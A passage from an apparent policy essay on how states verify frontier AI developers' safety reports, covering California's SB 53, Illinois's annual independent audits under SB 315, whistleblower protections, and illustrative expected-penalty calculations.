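So far, California has relied more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the 2025 report called for independent verification, citing the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can mislead the public even when evidence is available. The group adds that SB 53 imposes no general duty on companies to reduce the catastrophic risks they find. A developer could report such a risk accurately and legally do nothing about it, unless its own framework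 promised a response.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the law as "vague" on accountability because it doesn't require independent audits. That score means little by itself, because it measures the law against principles that legislators never adopted. The analysis also goes too far in saying that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", since developers must publish the results of their risk assessments too. But with no audit required, those results are still the company's own account. The analysis notes that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board, but the governor vetoed it.

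Different people can check different parts of a developer's account. Anyone can see whether a required document is on a website. Customers can test how a released model behaves, but they can't check whether the company tested it properly before release. Rival developers who mark their models' answers with hidden patterns may be able to detect that another model was trained on those answers. Only the data workers, the company and its contractors are likely to know whether the company paid the workers what it claims.

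Outsiders can check a company's safety tests or internal monitoring only if the company gives them access. In 2026, OpenAI widened its monitoring of its own AI agents after outside testers, working under a voluntary arrangement with the company, reported gaps. Such scrutiny can benefit a company, but one with more to hide can decline it.

*Trust but Verify* argues that California needs to strengthen the pool of organizations that can evaluate AI, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also says the state must decide early on questions such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices affect whether anyone can enforce the law, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

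Few people seem to have the necessary knowledge, and the state needs to hire from the same small group as the companies it oversees. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### Illinois's outside audits

Illinois has done the most to fill this gap. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the state's law as a move from transparency to verification. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

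Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report must cover any material deviations from the framework, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

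These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor paid a fixed fee this year can still hope to be hired again next year, and that hope was the underlying problem in Gujarat. The summaries of the law also don't mention anything like the unannounced repeat measurements that helped keep Gujarat's auditors honest. An AI auditor would probably have more reputation to lose than a small Indian testing firm, and several large developers may watch how it treats their competitors, but it isn't yet known whether these pressures will be enough to keep it honest.

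Illinois could adopt more of the Gujarat design. The law already makes large developers pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, and the state could collect audit fees the same way. It could also assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests.

An Illinois audit measures compliance with the developer's own framework, so a company with a vague framework could get an excellent report. The audit would still catch a developer that ignored a specific promise. According to Morrison Foerster, the state agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy of the report. Developers must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators could seek it later if they had a reason to look.

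In Illinois, an unfavorable audit could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same limits as in New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits make it more likely that someone will notice a violation, but the fine is still small for a large developer.

### Employees as a shortcut

An employee who goes to the attorney general can bypass much of the chain, because the violation no longer has to appear in a published document or catch an outsider's eye. Return to the developer that skipped its test. If there is a 30% chance that an employee reports the omission, and the state wins a $1 million penalty in half of such cases, this route alone gives an expected penalty of $150,000:

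0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million = $150,000

That is almost 17 times the $9,000 from the published record. The numbers are again invented, but a difference like this is why whistleblower protection may matter more than another page in a system card.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but protected employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They therefore don't have to persuade a busy attorney general's office to take up their case.

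However, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law's specific protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees colleagues switch off a monitoring system may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law might still protect that engineer for reporting a legal violation, but the uncertainty may deter someone who would be risking a career.

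The word "illusion" in Winshell's headline is therefore too strong for staff who work directly on these risks, but it is a fair warning for everyone else. Illinois defines its specially protected employees similarly, but it also amended its general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations of the AI act, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Large developers there must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and report quarterly to officers and directors, excluding any who are implicated.

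Employees can report only what they know about and recognize as wrong, so they are a good check on a manager who orders staff to skip a test but a poor one on a danger nobody in the company has noticed.

### Consequences other than fines

The calculation with the $9,000 result counts only the legal penalty, and defenders of disclosure can fairly object that companies fear other things more. Suppose that news of the skipped test would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue 1% of its sales, or $200 million. Keep the same chances that someone records, discloses and notices the violation, which multiply to 9%, and assume only a 5% chance that customers then react:

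0.09 × 0.05 × $200 million = $900,000

The expected commercial loss is 100 times the expected fine, so a disclosure law may have force even if its statutory penalty is small. But this calculation depends on readers who can understand the disclosures and customers who care enough to leave.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. In Indonesia, prosecutions were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen money often had to return it in public. Olken considers this social penalty more important than the remote threat of a criminal case. Investors also reacted to mine-safety records once those records appeared in financial filings. But unlike village officials, who live among the people at the meeting, an AI company's managers may never meet anyone their decisions put at risk. Pressure from investors or the company's own staff is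 probably closer to the village meeting than general public disapproval is.

Outsiders can also try to hold a company to promises it has published. The Midas Project could allege that OpenAI had broken its commitments only because OpenAI had made them public. Reporters could then ask the company and the attorney general about specific sentences. Courts can judge the same sentences under older laws, as California's lawsuit over OpenAI's security claims shows. If OpenAI had kept its safety policy private, critics would have had to argue about what a responsible developer should do, which is much harder to settle.

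Disclosure laws may also make stronger laws easier to pass. Illinois took most of its bill's structure from California and New York and added audits. The bill passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, which suggests that mandatory verification had become much less controversial than when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. But lawmakers in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills with outside audits in 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, so the idea of auditing developers didn't depend on anything the first year of disclosures revealed.
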